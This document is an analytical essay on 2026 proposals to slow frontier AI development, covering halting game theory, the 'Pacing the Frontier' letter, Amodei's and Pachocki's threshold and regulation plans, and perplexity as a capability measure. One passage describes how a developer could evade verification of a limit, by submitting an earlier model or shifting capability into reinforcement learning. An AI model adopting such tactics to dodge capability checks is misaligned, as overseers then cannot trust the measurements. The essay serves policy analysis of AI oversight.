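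Real developers also choose more than once. They can halt for six weeks, see what the others do, and decide again. This makes cooperation easier, because a company can promise to halt for as long as its competitors do. Conitzer concedes that the button in his game is a simplification and that many attempts at recursive self-improvement would fail. He adds that developers could make the choice sharp by agreeing on a clear red line.

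What an agreement to halt needs depends on whether the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma at r = 3/4, a developer gains 1/4 by starting even when it is sure the other will halt, so the agreement needs a penalty larger than 1/4. In the stag hunt at r = 3/2, neither developer wants to be the only one to break the agreement, so they mainly need reliable information about each other.

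### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's first essay

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison, who blogs about software and AI, gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

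The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, which they say the world does not yet have (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they do not call for a stop or a pause. They argue that no company or country can slow down alone. The letter sets no threshold, so it cannot serve as a rule. It is more useful as the kind of assurance a stag hunt requires, because each company's leaders now know that senior people at the others want a way to slow down.

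In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his three-step plan. First, companies would take on embedded evaluators permanently. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

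The evaluators are the most useful part for a developer deciding whether to halt alone, because they could tell each company whether the others were keeping their commitments. The second step is harder. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. He thinks spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but that depends on how fast the research would go.

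### Pachocki's limits

In September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In "Perplexity and Intelligence", published on 22 November, he proposed that developers decide when to stop by agreeing on limits, which they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the present method of monitoring a model's chain of thought.

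He would measure the limits partly by perplexity. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, and average this over a long text. The average is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

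The Vanguard USA (2026) gives Pachocki's figures, which come from parts of its own code that OpenAI had kept out of training. The middle column below converts them into the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
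| below 0.8 | over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematics problems that OpenAI had set its models |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities |

The last row is a forecast from a few data points from one company. If it is roughly right, there is little room left. A limit at 0.70 would be only 0.06 below the model that began solving open problems, a smaller gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Pachocki did not propose 0.70 or any other value, and according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, he gave no starting date either.

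Mint's *Explained* quotes his serious caveats. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures, so their figures are not directly comparable. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest achievable perplexity, and a small improvement near that limit may bring a large jump in ability. The most awkward caveat is that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.

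Lower perplexity does not always mean more right answers, either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a less accurate model can have lower perplexity if it is confident enough. Suppose one model answers every yes-or-no question correctly but with only 51% confidence, while another always answers with 90% confidence and is wrong on one question in ten. The second model has a log-perplexity of 0.33, compared with 0.67 for the first.

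Perplexity is attractive for a chain of successors because, as Pachocki points out, developers could use it no matter how much of the development they had automated. They could therefore compare N+1 with N even if N had done most of the work of building N+1. But perplexity measures capability, so any assurance about alignment would have to come from the milestone.

### The two proposals of 30 November

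OpenAI took up Pachocki's idea in a statement that Sam Altman co-wrote. Under the proposal, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at successive thresholds before building more powerful systems, and the limits could change as safeguards improved. OpenAI did not give a number for any threshold. According to A News, the company also cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

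This puts the burden of proof in the same place as the margin rule. OpenAI also warns that a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. This concern goes beyond the margin rule and is a reason to monitor even well-aligned systems.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes principles Amodei published the same day for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become mandatory, modeled on bank supervision. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

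The other two principles deal with pace. One would bar a much more capable model from helping to advance later frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except through safety work, and would let an agency extend the wait. The other would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He suggests no values for the thresholds, which a qualified agency would set.

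A developer that built one generation every four weeks, the pace in OpenAI's definition of critical, would build about 13 successors a year. The wait of 60 to 90 days after each one would cut that to three or four. But like Anthropic's 14-day trial, the wait would not require N to pass a test, so N could start work on N+1 on day 91 unless the agency extended the wait.

| | Threshold | What developers must show | Enforcement | What allows work to restart |
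|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin rule | A margin above the alignment threshold | That N has the margin | The developer | Better evidence, or a repaired N |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | None | Nothing yet | None yet | Not specified |
| Amodei, September | Common standards, still to be written | That they follow their stated practices | Voluntary at first, with evaluators | Not specified |
| Pachocki | A level of perplexity and other measures | A milestone in understanding and monitoring | Agreement among developers | Reaching the milestone |
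| OpenAI, 30 November | Successive limits, the first based on monitoring | Sufficient safeguards | Agreement among developers | Showing the safeguards |
| Amodei, November | Capability levels set by an agency | Safety to match the capability | Law, with power to block training | End of the wait, or meeting the standard |

Pachocki and OpenAI come closest to the margin rule on proof, and Amodei's law comes closest on enforcement and timing, since it would require an alignment assessment before training began. A law that combined them would be fairly strong, but it would still lack a pass mark for alignment, so a company could assess its model's alignment, find the answer unclear, and proceed.

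### Checking what rivals report

Pachocki's proposal leaves out the details that a wary competitor would ask for. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he does not specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

The measurements are also difficult to check. OpenAI's test text is its own private code, so Google cannot rerun the test without seeing it. A shared test would need text that no developer had trained on, and somebody trustworthy to keep it secret. Companies usually want to score well on benchmarks, but a company near the limit would want its model to look worse than it is. It could submit an earlier version, or it could stop pretraining just short of the limit and add capability through reinforcement learning. Evaluators inside the company could catch the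 first trick by testing the model themselves. Detecting the second would require the "other measurements" that Pachocki leaves open.

Verification matters more in some versions of the game than in others. At r = 3/2 with no added damage, each developer has to believe that the chance of the other starting is below one in three. Good evaluators might well provide that much assurance. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a company might break the agreement even if it trusted everyone else to keep it, and evaluators could not remove that temptation. Amodei's case for a binding law is strongest in the prisoner's dilemma. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his similar argument that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

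### Whom the limits would favour

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thinks Amodei's plan would let the leading companies write the rules and shut others out, since the leaders can afford large legal teams. He also calls the regulator a single point of failure, because Amodei explains how to align AI but not the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker reports both objections.

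The worry about officials is fair, and clear legal procedures would answer only part of it. The worry about leading companies depends on the kind of limit. Amodei's law would exempt small companies until they approached the frontier, but they would then face audits and licensed testers that their rivals could pay for more easily. A common ceiling would instead favor followers. If the limit were a log-perplexity of 0.70, a leader at 0.72 would have to stop almost at once, while a follower at 0.80 could keep improving until it caught up. Leading companies have the most to lose from a ceiling, so their support for one is harder to dismiss as self-interest, though self-interest could still influence which number they accept.

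Others think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that safety experts expect the law Amodei proposes to miss the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would remove the need to prove an alignment margin, but it would also permanently give up the benefits of such AI and need at least as much enforcement as a limit.

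### Governments that do not want to slow down

All of the stronger proposals eventually need government involvement, and the two governments that matter most, the US and China, have shown little interest in slowing down. After Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals have met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

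Trump has used the danger of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules. Amodei instead proposes widening the American lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres, so that American companies could be careful without falling behind. In Conitzer's terms, this is an attempt to stop the other player from starting, so that one side can halt without an agreement.

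It would provide a limited amount of time. If only American companies waited 60 to 90 days after each new model, and nothing else changed, two to six waits would use up even the six- to 12-month lead that Amodei considers the usual maximum. The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach, since they are much of what the Global Times complained about. Amodei wants both the controls and an agreement, and applauds the two countries' new hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a reasonable start, but it would not show either government whether the other's companies had started work on a successor.

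The US government has restricted particular models. Fortune reports that earlier in 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Those restrictions covered finished models with capabilities that officials had already identified. To enforce the margin rule, officials would have to stop a company from building its next model because it had not proved that its current one was well enough aligned.
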